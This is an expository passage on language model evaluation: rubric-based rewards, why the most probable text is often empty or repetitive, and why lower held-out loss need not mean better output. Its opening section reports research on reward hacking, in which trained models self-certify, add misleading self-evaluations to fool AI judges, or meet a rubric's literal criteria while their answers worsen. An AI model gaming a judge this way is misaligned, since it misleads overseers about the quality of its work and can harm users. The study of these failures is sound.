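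### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics also give a scorer information about the particular request. A rubric lists criteria such as "mentions that the two drugs interact" and "advises the patient to ask a pharmacist". An AI judge checks the response against each criterion, and the combined result becomes the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical or legal advice, where no program can verify the answer. Like MQM, rubrics replace one overall impression with narrower questions, which AI judges tend to answer more reliably.

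The judge can still make mistakes that training exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the judge's biases from random noise and attributes reward hacking to the biases. One of them is self-certification, in which the judge gives a response credit for stating that it meets the requirements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers, and these evaluations misled the judge. The developers then added criteria against this behavior.

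The rubric itself can also be the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes findings that models learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers get worse overall. A response could mention the drug interaction and the pharmacist, meeting both criteria above, and still recommend a dangerous dose. Scoring a summary against a fixed list of facts has the same weakness, except that here the system also trains on the list.

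Partial credit can lead a model to learn some criteria and not others, even when every criterion is sensible and the judge makes no mistakes. Shang and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with two constraints, giving half the reward for each. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only responses that met both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. Rewarding only full marks may not work with a long rubric, though, because a model that never meets every criterion would never receive a reward.

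Researchers have proposed repairs to rubric-based rewards at different stages. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model never trains twice on the same rubric. If the score is the share of criteria met, this doesn't change any response's average score, so it can't correct a judge that is biased on every criterion. Any benefit has to come from how training reacts to a changing target. *RubricArmor* instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests automatically generated rubrics as reward signals by using them to score misleading answers to impossible tasks. If a confident solution earns full marks, the rubric is plainly defective. This test resembles training a small translation system on a metric to see what it produces.

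## Why the most probable text is often poor

A language model gives every text a probability, so it can score a text without raters or references. The most probable text is often among the worst, although the model learned its probabilities from human writing. Depending on the task, that text may be empty or repeat one phrase over and over, even when most random samples from the same model are reasonable.

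### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more probable result of each flip. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads. The coin therefore gives exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time and between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time. The probability of 100 heads is roughly 7 × 10⁻²³.

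The information content of an outcome is its negative log-probability, so improbable outcomes have more of it. Entropy is the average information content:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) × log p(x)

For this coin, the entropy is 0.673 nats per flip, or 67.3 nats for 100 flips. A sequence with 60 heads has an information content of 67.3 nats, and a sequence of 100 heads has 51.1. The standard deviation of information content across random sequences is 2.0 nats, so 100 heads is about eight standard deviations below average.

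The typical set contains the sequences whose information content per flip is close to the entropy. For N flips and a chosen margin ε, these are the sequences for which

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) × log P(x₁ … x_N) ≤ H + ε

where H is the entropy of one flip. With 100 flips and a margin of 0.05, the typical set contains every sequence with 48 to 72 heads, which together have 99% of the probability. For any margin, however small, this share approaches 100% as the number of flips grows. The single most probable outcome, known as the mode, lies outside the set.

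A text in which every word is the most predictable one is like 100 coin flips that all land heads. The comparison isn't exact, because each word depends on the words before it, while coin flips are independent.

### Empty translations and repeated phrases

Finding a language model's most probable text is difficult because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Beam search is a shortcut that extends a fixed number of partial texts, often 5 to 10, by every possible token at each step, then keeps only the most probable results. It can miss the most probable text if that text begins with an improbable token.

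Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so once a partial translation is less probable than some complete translation, the search can skip everything that begins that way. They applied this to 2,169 English–German test sentences:

| Search method | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
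|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step (greedy) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. Keeping 100 partial translations instead of 10 made this failure slightly less common, at 53.6% of sentences, but lowered BLEU because the translations became too short.

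An empty translation can be the most probable one because its probability depends on a single prediction, that the text ends immediately. If a model gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 2 in 10 million. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in a million would be more probable. The most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

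In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The perplexities below are GPT-2 Large's scores for its own generated text, so a low value does not indicate a good model.

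| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy search | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Human writing is far less predictable than the output of beam search. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made a further repetition more probable, for nearly every phrase they tried, including randomly chosen ones. A search for probable text is therefore unlikely to leave a loop once it has entered one.

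Unrestricted sampling fails in the opposite way, by regularly choosing unsuitable tokens. There are tens of thousands of these, each with a tiny probability, but if together they have 5% of the probability at every step, a 200-token text will contain about ten of them. Each can make the rest of the text worse. Nucleus sampling removes most of them by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. It brought the text's perplexity close to that of human writing and scored best on a measure that combines human judgments with diversity.

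Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which would make the most predictable text unnatural in any language. They expected larger models trained with the same objective to have this problem too.

### Human ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured directly how probability relates to human judgments of quality. They asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying probabilities on a five-point scale. Every continuation had 30 tokens, so length could not affect the result.

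Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a prompt that began an article about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 was passable sports writing, while one with −14 copied the prompt. A continuation of another prompt, with −229, was gibberish. The exact turning point is uncertain because there were only 100 texts, but the rise and fall are clear.

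Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so random sampling will rarely produce these texts, but a search for the highest-probability text will return almost only these.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the part of the curve where ratings rise with likelihood. They sampled whole texts, favoring probable ones, and discarded any beyond the turning point. This performed worse than the usual token-by-token methods, so likelihood isn't necessarily a good target even in that range.

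### The expected information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed an explanation based on entropy. If people use language to communicate efficiently, a text with too much information is hard to process and one with too little is boring. Their expected information hypothesis is that text seems human when its information content is close to the average for human language:

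H(p) − ε ≤ −log p(y) ≤ H(p) + ε

where y is the text, p is the distribution of human text and ε is some margin. Since nobody knows p, they substituted the probabilities of a language model, q.

Meister and colleagues tested the hypothesis on stories by GPT-2 and news summaries by BART, after fine-tuning each model for its task. For each story prompt or news article, they generated texts with greedy search, beam search, several kinds of sampling and minimum Bayes risk decoding. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria: fluency and naturalness for stories, and quality and accuracy for summaries. To estimate the entropy for each input, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the model, computed the information content of each, and averaged these values. They set ε to the standard deviation of the same values.

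For each input, they took the human-written text and the three highest-rated generated texts. These texts fell inside the interval significantly more often than random samples did. Texts inside the interval also had higher average ratings than texts outside it, while the lowest-rated texts tended to have far too little information. The pattern remained after they divided information content by length.

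The test properly covers only half of the hypothesis. Fewer than 5% of the rated texts had more information than the interval allows, because most of the generation methods favor probable text. The test therefore mainly shows that overly predictable text is bad, which agrees with the results on repetition. All the texts were in English, and Meister and colleagues chose the width of the interval after seeing how the good texts were distributed.

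The mathematics of typical sets doesn't prove the hypothesis either. The theorem about coin flips extends only to processes whose statistics are stable over time, and language models don't meet its conditions. Information content is also a single number, which isn't enough to identify good text. In the coin example, 60 heads in a row followed by 40 tails has exactly average information content, but most people would suspect that the coin had been tampered with.

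A model's entropy can also differ from the information content of good human text. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, human text had about 2.5 units of information per token under GPT-2, while unrestricted samples had about 3.1. Zhang and colleagues' turning point was likewise at a much higher probability than the average sample. For the fine-tuned story model that Meister and colleagues used, the model's entropy and the information content of human text happened to be close.

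### Fiction by people and by newer models

Newer models show a gap in the other direction. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested 28 models on short stories from *The New Yorker* and writing workshops. Each model received the beginning of a story, wrote a next sentence of the same length as the author's, and then scored both sentences.

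The human sentence typically had two to four times as much information per token as the model's own. The ratio was above two even for base models and usually higher after instruction training. If a model had learned the distribution of these stories perfectly, human sentences and its own random samples would have the same average information content. A ratio of two therefore suggests that the models had not learned this distribution well and that a model's entropy is a poor estimate of how predictable a good story should be.

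Because a model may rate its own output as unusually probable, Sui relied more on a measure of how much the preceding text raises a sentence's probability. The models followed the context more closely than human writers did by this measure too, and the gap was about a quarter wider for creative writing than for essays or news. The simpler ratio was around three in all three genres, so models' greater predictability isn't limited to fiction.

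Sui also reports that less predictable sentences had higher quality, but this evidence is weak. A reward model trained on experts' preferences, rather than people, rated the sentences. The average correlation between information content and quality was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for the models' sentences, so predictability accounted for about 1% of the variation in quality or less. In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of information. The direction of the correlation agrees with the earlier studies, but it gives developers little reason to expect better stories from simply making a model less predictable.

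### Four explanations for bad modes

The expected information hypothesis describes how probable good text tends to be, but doesn't explain why a model gives the highest probability to an empty or repetitive text. Researchers have suggested four causes, which can act together.

One explanation is model error. Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as evidence that models don't properly account for whether a translation preserves the source's meaning. The share of sentences whose most probable translation was empty fell from 51.8% to 25.8% in a larger and better-tuned system, as one would expect if model error were responsible.

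Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame poor translations more on the search for the mode, the single most probable output, than on the model. Suppose a sentence has 10,000 good translations that share 90% of the probability equally. Each has a probability of 0.009%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.1% is the mode, even though only about 1 in 1,000 samples would be empty.

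Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 samples for each sentence from systems translating between English and either German, Nepali or Sinhala. On German news, in both directions, the samples together covered less than 10% of the probability on average, and for over 40% of the sentences all 1,000 samples were different. The samples were similar to human translations in length and word patterns, while beam search usually produced shorter text. Among sentences with at least one empty sample, an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The systems had therefore learned a good deal about translation that their most probable translations did not show.

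On this view, a better method would draw on the whole distribution. Eikema and Aziz used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which favors translations that resemble the other samples, so an occasional empty one does no harm. With 30 samples, it scored 28.8 on the word-matching metric METEOR, compared with 28.6 for beam search. This comparison favors minimum Bayes risk decoding, because it also used METEOR to choose its translations.

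Length bias is another possible cause, because every added token lowers a text's probability. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable translations were only slightly longer than that. When they fixed the length to that of the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU. Using the reference's length raised exact search to 37.9. Length therefore seems to cause most of the damage in translation. However, these results cover only about half of the test set, and beam search scored well above its overall average on this half. Length can't explain why the texts that Zhang and colleagues studied became repetitive at high probabilities, because those texts were all equally long.

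The last cause is bad training text. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that a model can have a bad mode without making any error. If one in every 1,000 translations in the training data is blank by mistake, a perfect model of that data gives a blank translation a probability of 0.1%. In the example with 10,000 good translations, this makes the blank translation the mode.

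One remedy is to search for the most probable text among those without a particular defect, for example by fixing the length. Exact searches with such restrictions found more fluent and relevant text than unrestricted ones, in both translation and language models. The unrestricted mode, meaning the single most probable text, was still degenerate in several versions of LLaMA-7B, a much larger model than those in the early studies. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) takes a similar position, agreeing with Eikema and Aziz that the mode is inadequate but asking what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable text can still be useful.

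### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could separate model error from bad data by training a model on artificial text with a known distribution, including a chosen share of blank outputs. If the model gave blanks a probability equal to that share, the data would explain it, and any excess would be model error. For real text, they could run a less exact version of this test by cleaning the data and retraining the same model.

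Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, tested how much the number of acceptable outputs matters. They trained translation systems of the same type and size on transcripts of TED talks, cutting varying amounts from the end of each source sentence but keeping the full English translation as the target. The task ranged from ordinary translation, when the systems saw the whole source, to one with many plausible translations, when they saw only the first 10%.

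Beam search output contained almost no repetition when the model received the full source, but a great deal when it received only 10%. Length errors also grew as the source shrank. Riley and Chiang had not expected this, because researchers had mostly reported length bias in translation. Random samples had no repetition problem and only a slight length bias at any setting. These results support the view that a bad mode is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution, and that modes get worse when many answers are acceptable.

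However, the total spread of probability isn't a sufficient explanation. Riley and Chiang also raised entropy with label smoothing, a training technique that gives every token in the vocabulary a little probability, and it had very little effect on repetition or length. But label smoothing mostly spreads probability over wrong words, and Eikema and Aziz's explanation depends on competition between good translations, so the experiment doesn't rule out their explanation. It also doesn't rule out model error, because a model may make worse estimates when it sees less of the source.

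### Where likelihood tracks quality

High likelihood is a better sign of quality when a task has one right answer. If a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, and it occurs in about 90% of trials. Grammar correction is closer to this case than translation is. Riley and Chiang describe a 2022 study by Felix Stahlberg and colleagues in which grammar correction models concentrated their probability on a few outputs, and the most probable output was adequate.

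Developers can also train a model to assign higher likelihood to better text. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) took about 2,000 English sentences per target language, collected 16 translations of each, and scored the translations with a quality estimator from the COMET family. They then trained a translation model to increase the Pearson correlation between these scores and the log-likelihoods it assigned to the translations, and also trained it on the best translation of each sentence.

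After this training, ordinary beam search scored as well on COMET as sampling 100 translations and choosing the best with a quality estimator. People compared 200 of the new model's English–Chinese translations with the original model's and rated the new ones higher in 106 cases and lower in 32. The new model's average log-likelihood per token also agreed with expert ratings better than CometKiwi's scores did on English–German and English–Russian data from 2022.

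The same approach did badly at WMT25, where the likelihood-based entry UvA-MT had a system-level agreement of only 0.466. The earlier test covered two language pairs with plenty of training data, while WMT25 averaged results over 14 pairs, with paragraph-length texts and several languages that models handle poorly. CometKiwi also did badly there, so training likelihood to imitate a similar estimator could have passed on the estimator's weaknesses. Likelihood itself measures how closely a translation resembles the scoring model's own output, so a better system that phrases things differently can lose points.

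UvA-MT was more useful for detecting catastrophic translations. In tests by Lavie and colleagues, it reached an F1 of 69% for Serbian and 49% for Bhojpuri, well above COMET-22. A model given the target language should assign a low probability to text in the wrong language or script. For Russian, where catastrophic translations were mostly of other kinds, its F1 was only 10%.

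## Why lower held-out loss need not mean better output

Held-out loss is a model's cross-entropy on human text outside its training data, so a lower loss means the model gives that text a higher likelihood. Developers use it to compare models because it takes little compute and usually changes smoothly during training. A model with a lower loss predicts human text better, but it doesn't necessarily write better text. One reason is that the loss is measured on text people wrote, so it barely reflects bad text the model would write itself. Another is that the loss is an average over tokens, and only a few of them may decide whether an answer is right.

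### A good predictor that writes noise

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a model that predicts well and produces almost nothing but noise. They wrote about images, but the argument works for text too. Let p be a good language model and q a model that picks tokens at random. For each new text, a combined model m uses p 1% of the time and q 99% of the time:

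m(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

About 99 of every 100 texts from m are gibberish. But m(x) is never smaller than 0.01 × p(x), so for any human text

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The combined model loses at most log 100, or 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm), per text. For a 500-token text, that is at most 0.0092 nats per token, which would raise perplexity from 10 to 10.09. Jurafsky and Martin's two best models of the *Wall Street Journal* differed by 0.44 nats per token, almost 50 times as much.

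The combined model predicts well because human text quickly rules out the noise. After reading some text x, the weight it puts on p is

weight = 1 / (1 + 99 × q(x) / p(x))

Suppose q chooses uniformly among 50,000 tokens and p gives each token of the human text a probability of 5%. The weight on p is then 96% after one token and 99.998% after two, so nearly all of the extra loss comes from the first token.

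A chatbot built this way would answer normally, because the user's question would already have ruled out the noise. The noise would ruin its answers only if the random choice between p and q came after the question, which would again raise the loss by at most 4.61 nats per answer.

This example proves only that a low loss can't guarantee good output. Nobody would build such a model, and we can't conclude that ordinary training produces one. More realistically, a model might follow p but have a 1% chance of choosing a random token at each step. This raises the loss by at most about 0.01 nats per token, about the same as before. Yet more than 99% of 500-token texts would contain at least one random token. Nucleus sampling removes most of these tokens without changing the model's held-out loss.

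The opposite case is a model that recites one of ten excellent essays. Raters would like every sample, at least until the essays started to repeat. But the model gives every other text a probability of zero, so its held-out perplexity is infinite. Mixing it with p in the same proportions, 99 to 1, makes the perplexity finite and still produces an excellent essay 99% of the time. The losses of this mixture and the noise mixture are both within 4.61 nats per text of p's, so they are nearly the same.

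### Covering what people write

Training on likelihood reduces the KL divergence from human text to the model. The loss therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving a very low probability to something people do write, and much less for spreading some probability over text that nobody would write. Raters see only what the model produces, so they notice the bad text but not the missing kinds of good text.

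Suppose half of all replies to a certain email are formal and half are casual. A small model can't separate the two styles, so it either covers both and produces some muddled replies, or writes nearly always in one style. Assume the model matches human writing within each style.

| | Formal | Casual | Muddled | KL divergence from human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Covering model | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 |
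| Narrow model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.76 |

The covering model scores better on likelihood even though half of its replies are muddled, but raters would probably prefer the narrow model. Researchers call the first model's behavior mode-covering and the second's mode-seeking, where a mode is any cluster of similar outputs, not only the most probable one.

Theis and colleagues showed the same contrast by fitting a simple bell curve to data with several clusters. Minimizing the KL divergence produced a wide curve that also covered the empty space between clusters. Two other training objectives produced a narrow curve that covered one cluster and ignored the rest. Which curve is better depends on the use. A compression program has to handle every plausible image, but a program that repairs a damaged photograph may need only one convincing result. A chatbot answering a question is usually closer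 to the photo-repair program.

The conflict disappears if the model can match the distribution of human text exactly, because all of these objectives then have the same best solution. Better models should therefore assign less probability to muddled text. But even a perfect model would write only as well as the people it learned from, mistakes included, and raters may want something better than typical human text.

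### One wrong token among thousands

Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and one of them is a digit that makes it right or wrong. One model gives the correct digit a probability of 90%, and another gives it 10%, so the second model's loss on that token is 2.2 nats higher. If its loss is 0.005 nats lower on each of the other 499 tokens, that reduces its total by 2.5 nats. The second model then has the lower total loss, although it will get the digit wrong nine times in ten.

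Loss is an even weaker guide to output quality on long documents, because a model can predict most tokens from the last few sentences. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models built for long texts and found that their perplexity was inconsistent with their results on most tasks, which included question answering and summarization. LLaMA 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to theirs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that a method for extending a model's context length cut Llama-2-7B's perplexity on an arithmetic task from over 100 to 4.39 at 8,192 tokens. According to the paper, the lower perplexity did not guarantee successful reasoning over that distance.

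In 2025, Fang and colleagues proposed a remedy called LongPPL, which calculates perplexity only over tokens that depend on distant context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains how it selects them. A reference model scores each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk. A token belongs to the set K if the whole text makes it clearly easier to predict and the reference model then predicts it reasonably well. The score is

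LongPPL = exp[−(1/|K|) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)], summed over the tokens in K

In 10,000 government reports of about 32,750 tokens each, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found an average of only 466 qualifying tokens per report, or 1.42%. A large improvement of 0.5 nats on every one of these tokens would lower a model's ordinary loss by only 0.007 nats.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that ordinary perplexity predicts results well on short texts but much less well on long ones, where LongPPL, a corrected version, correlates robustly with results. But ordinary perplexity was the better predictor when *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out short chains of reasoning. Its rank correlation with how well they worked was 0.82, against 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions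 of LongPPL. LongPPL can also be unstable, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* excludes documents with fewer than 10 qualifying tokens because they sometimes produced extremely high values.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved that averaging can hide an error almost completely. The task was to copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With the usual ways of encoding position, changing one symbol in a long enough input hardly changes the model's predictions. A model that confidently copies a long string of zeros will therefore still write all zeros if the last symbol is changed to a one.

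That copy is wrong, but only one token has a high loss. If the model gives 99.9% probability to each of the 999 zeros and 0.1% to the final token, the average loss is 0.008 and the perplexity is 1.008. If a model copies zeros with complete certainty, its average loss on the wrong copy approaches zero as the string grows.

Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They also proved that the training signal from the wrong copy shrinks toward zero, so the averaging makes the error harder to correct as well as to see. The proof shows that such strings exist but does not show that they are common in ordinary text.

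### Confidence and accuracy

Scoring only the important tokens would leave another problem, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, c. If it is right in a share a of cases, its loss is

loss = −a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

Here are four such models:

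| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Less accurate, more confident | 85% | 85% | 0.42 |
| Well calibrated | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| More accurate, overconfident | 95% | 99.9% | 0.35 |

The model with 85% accuracy has a lower loss than the hesitant one, although it makes 50% more mistakes. The overconfident model makes half as many mistakes as the well-calibrated one but has a slightly higher loss. Penalizing poorly calibrated probabilities is sensible if somebody uses them, for example to decide which answers an expert should check, but it is misleading if people see only the answers.

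To find out how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 symbols, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst losses. This was one small model on a task that is notoriously difficult for transformers, but the result is still a reason to measure loss on text that resembles the intended use.

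### Meena: perplexity and human ratings

Perplexity has tracked human ratings very closely in at least one large experiment. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained many versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, on 40 billion words of social media conversation. The versions differed in size, architecture and training time. Crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. The specificity rating was necessary because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time.

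The human-rated score was the average of the two percentages. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in this score across versions of the bot when workers chatted freely with it, and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversations. The best version had the lowest perplexity, 10.2, and scored 72%, compared with 86% for people.

These versions, however, all learned from the same data with similar objectives, and each produced a reply by sampling 20 candidates and keeping the most probable. When Adiwardana and colleagues changed only how the best model chose its replies, its perplexity stayed the same, but its score from human raters rose from 72% to 79%, half the distance to the human level. Restricting sampling to the 40 most probable tokens raised the score to 74%, and a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%.

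A reply's probability was also a useful guide to its quality only up to a point. Replies chosen as the most probable of 20 candidates scored about 10 points higher than replies chosen at random, but those chosen from 400 were less sensible than those chosen from 20.

Adiwardana and colleagues note that their fixed conversations were mostly social chat, without difficult questions or arithmetic, and that the trend might not continue at lower perplexities. In an earlier study of small image patches, likelihood also correlated with how often samples fooled people. Theis and colleagues point out that all the models in that study were trained on likelihood, and that the correlation might disappear among models with different objectives.

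Research on scaling supports the same conclusion for a wider range of tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if the mix of training data is the same, whether they reached that loss with more parameters, more data or a different architecture. The relationship between loss and ability differs from task to task, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a better result. But if two models trained on the same mix have equal losses, a developer has little reason to expect either to be much better before further training.

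### Better prediction with less sensible topics

The best-known early evidence against likelihood as a measure of quality comes from topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and then tested whether the topics made sense to people.

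In one test, workers saw a topic's five most probable words and an intruder from another topic, and had to find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", "apple" is easy to spot. But one political topic included the word "taxis", and 87.5% of workers picked it instead of the real intruder. In the other test, workers read the beginning of an article and picked the one topic out of four that didn't belong to it.

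The correlated topic model had the best held-out likelihood in most comparisons but did worst in human evaluation. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its perplexity per word was about 1,615, compared with 1,680 for the standard model, latent Dirichlet allocation. Chang and colleagues suggest that its topics may overlap, which would make an intruder from a related topic hard to spot.

This result bears only indirectly on writing. Topic models ignore word order and can't produce a readable sentence, so the workers judged the models' internal categories rather than their output. Still, the experiment shows that a model that predicts better can learn categories that make less sense to people.

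### Equal loss, different potential

A model's internal organization also affects what developers can do with it later. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They trained models to fill in missing words until the models' loss came close to that limit. Then they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories.

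| | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had a perfect loss and the worst accuracy. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with more training after the loss had stopped falling.

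Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the model's parameters change slightly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the random noise in ordinary training moves a model toward flatter solutions once its loss is as low as possible. On their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, the deliberately harmed model scored more than twice as high as the normal one.

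These experiments show that models with equal loss can differ in how well they will learn something else. They don't show that one such model can write worse than another, since two models that give every word the same probability would produce the same output. This doesn't contradict *Small-Scale Experiments*, because the differences were clearest near the lowest possible loss, which models trained on real text rarely approach.

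### Lower loss before tuning, worse results after it

Developers almost always train a base model further before people use it, and the best base model may not become the best final one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in training and tuned each to follow instructions. More training had improved the untuned model on every task they tested, but after tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

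All of these versions came from a single run, and its changing learning rate might have caused the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and let every run finish its learning-rate schedule. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters, perplexity rose more in models that had trained for longer. Tuning had a similar effect. Early on, extra training improves a model more than it increases the damage from tuning, but past some point the added damage is larger. A lower learning rate during tuning can limit the damage, though the model may then learn the new task less well.

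The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B after up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have reached the turning point. Larger models may also be less vulnerable. Springer and colleagues found that longer training made models more sensitive to changes in their parameters, while Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their settings were very different. Liu and colleagues studied models already near the lowest possible loss on artificial text, while Springer and colleagues studied models still improving on web text.

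### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

Held-out loss can also be a better guide than a more direct measure of quality. Developers of reasoning models usually tune a model on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They often start the second stage from the tuned model with the highest accuracy. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this choice with hundreds of models on seven math benchmarks in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*.

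The table gives the rank correlation of three predictors with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The predictors are accuracy on a single attempt, loss on held-out worked solutions, and Pass@64, which is the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct.

| Predictor | Llama 3 8B, same tuning data | Mistral NeMo 12B, same tuning data | Llama 3 8B, different tuning data | Mistral NeMo 12B, different tuning data |
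|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not usable | Not usable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Training on the same solutions for many rounds kept raising single-attempt accuracy, but it eventually raised held-out loss too, and those models gained less from reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also gave quick gains that didn't last.

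A likely reason is that coverage is valuable at this stage. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first is more accurate on a single attempt, 50% against 10%, but its Pass@64 is still 50%, while the second's is 99.9%. Reinforcement learning can make a correct solution more frequent only if the model sometimes finds it. Training for likelihood pushes a model to cover everything, which produces muddled emails but here preserves solutions that later training can use.

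The loss could not be compared across different sets of tuning data, because each set had its own held-out solutions and some solutions are easier to predict than others. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3-4B out of these comparisons because its final accuracy hardly varied with the tuning it received. All the tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so they don't show whether held-out loss would predict human preferences equally well.

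### When loss is a good guide

Held-out loss is most reliable for comparing models that share a tokenizer, a mix of training data, a decoding method and any later training, when the held-out text is similar to what the models will have to write. A developer choosing between two model sizes to train on the same dataset usually meets these conditions. The loss is less reliable for comparing a model trained on web pages with one trained on textbooks, because it will partly reflect which model's training data is more like the test text.

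Even when models share a dataset, their loss doesn't always predict specialized abilities. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared models with small differences in architecture and found that neither their loss in initial training nor in later training on long texts correlated well with their ability to use long contexts. In translation, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that training loss can keep falling while BLEU or COMET scores get worse. Those metrics have their own faults, so a drop in them doesn't prove that readers would like the translations less, but it is a good reason to have readers judge them.

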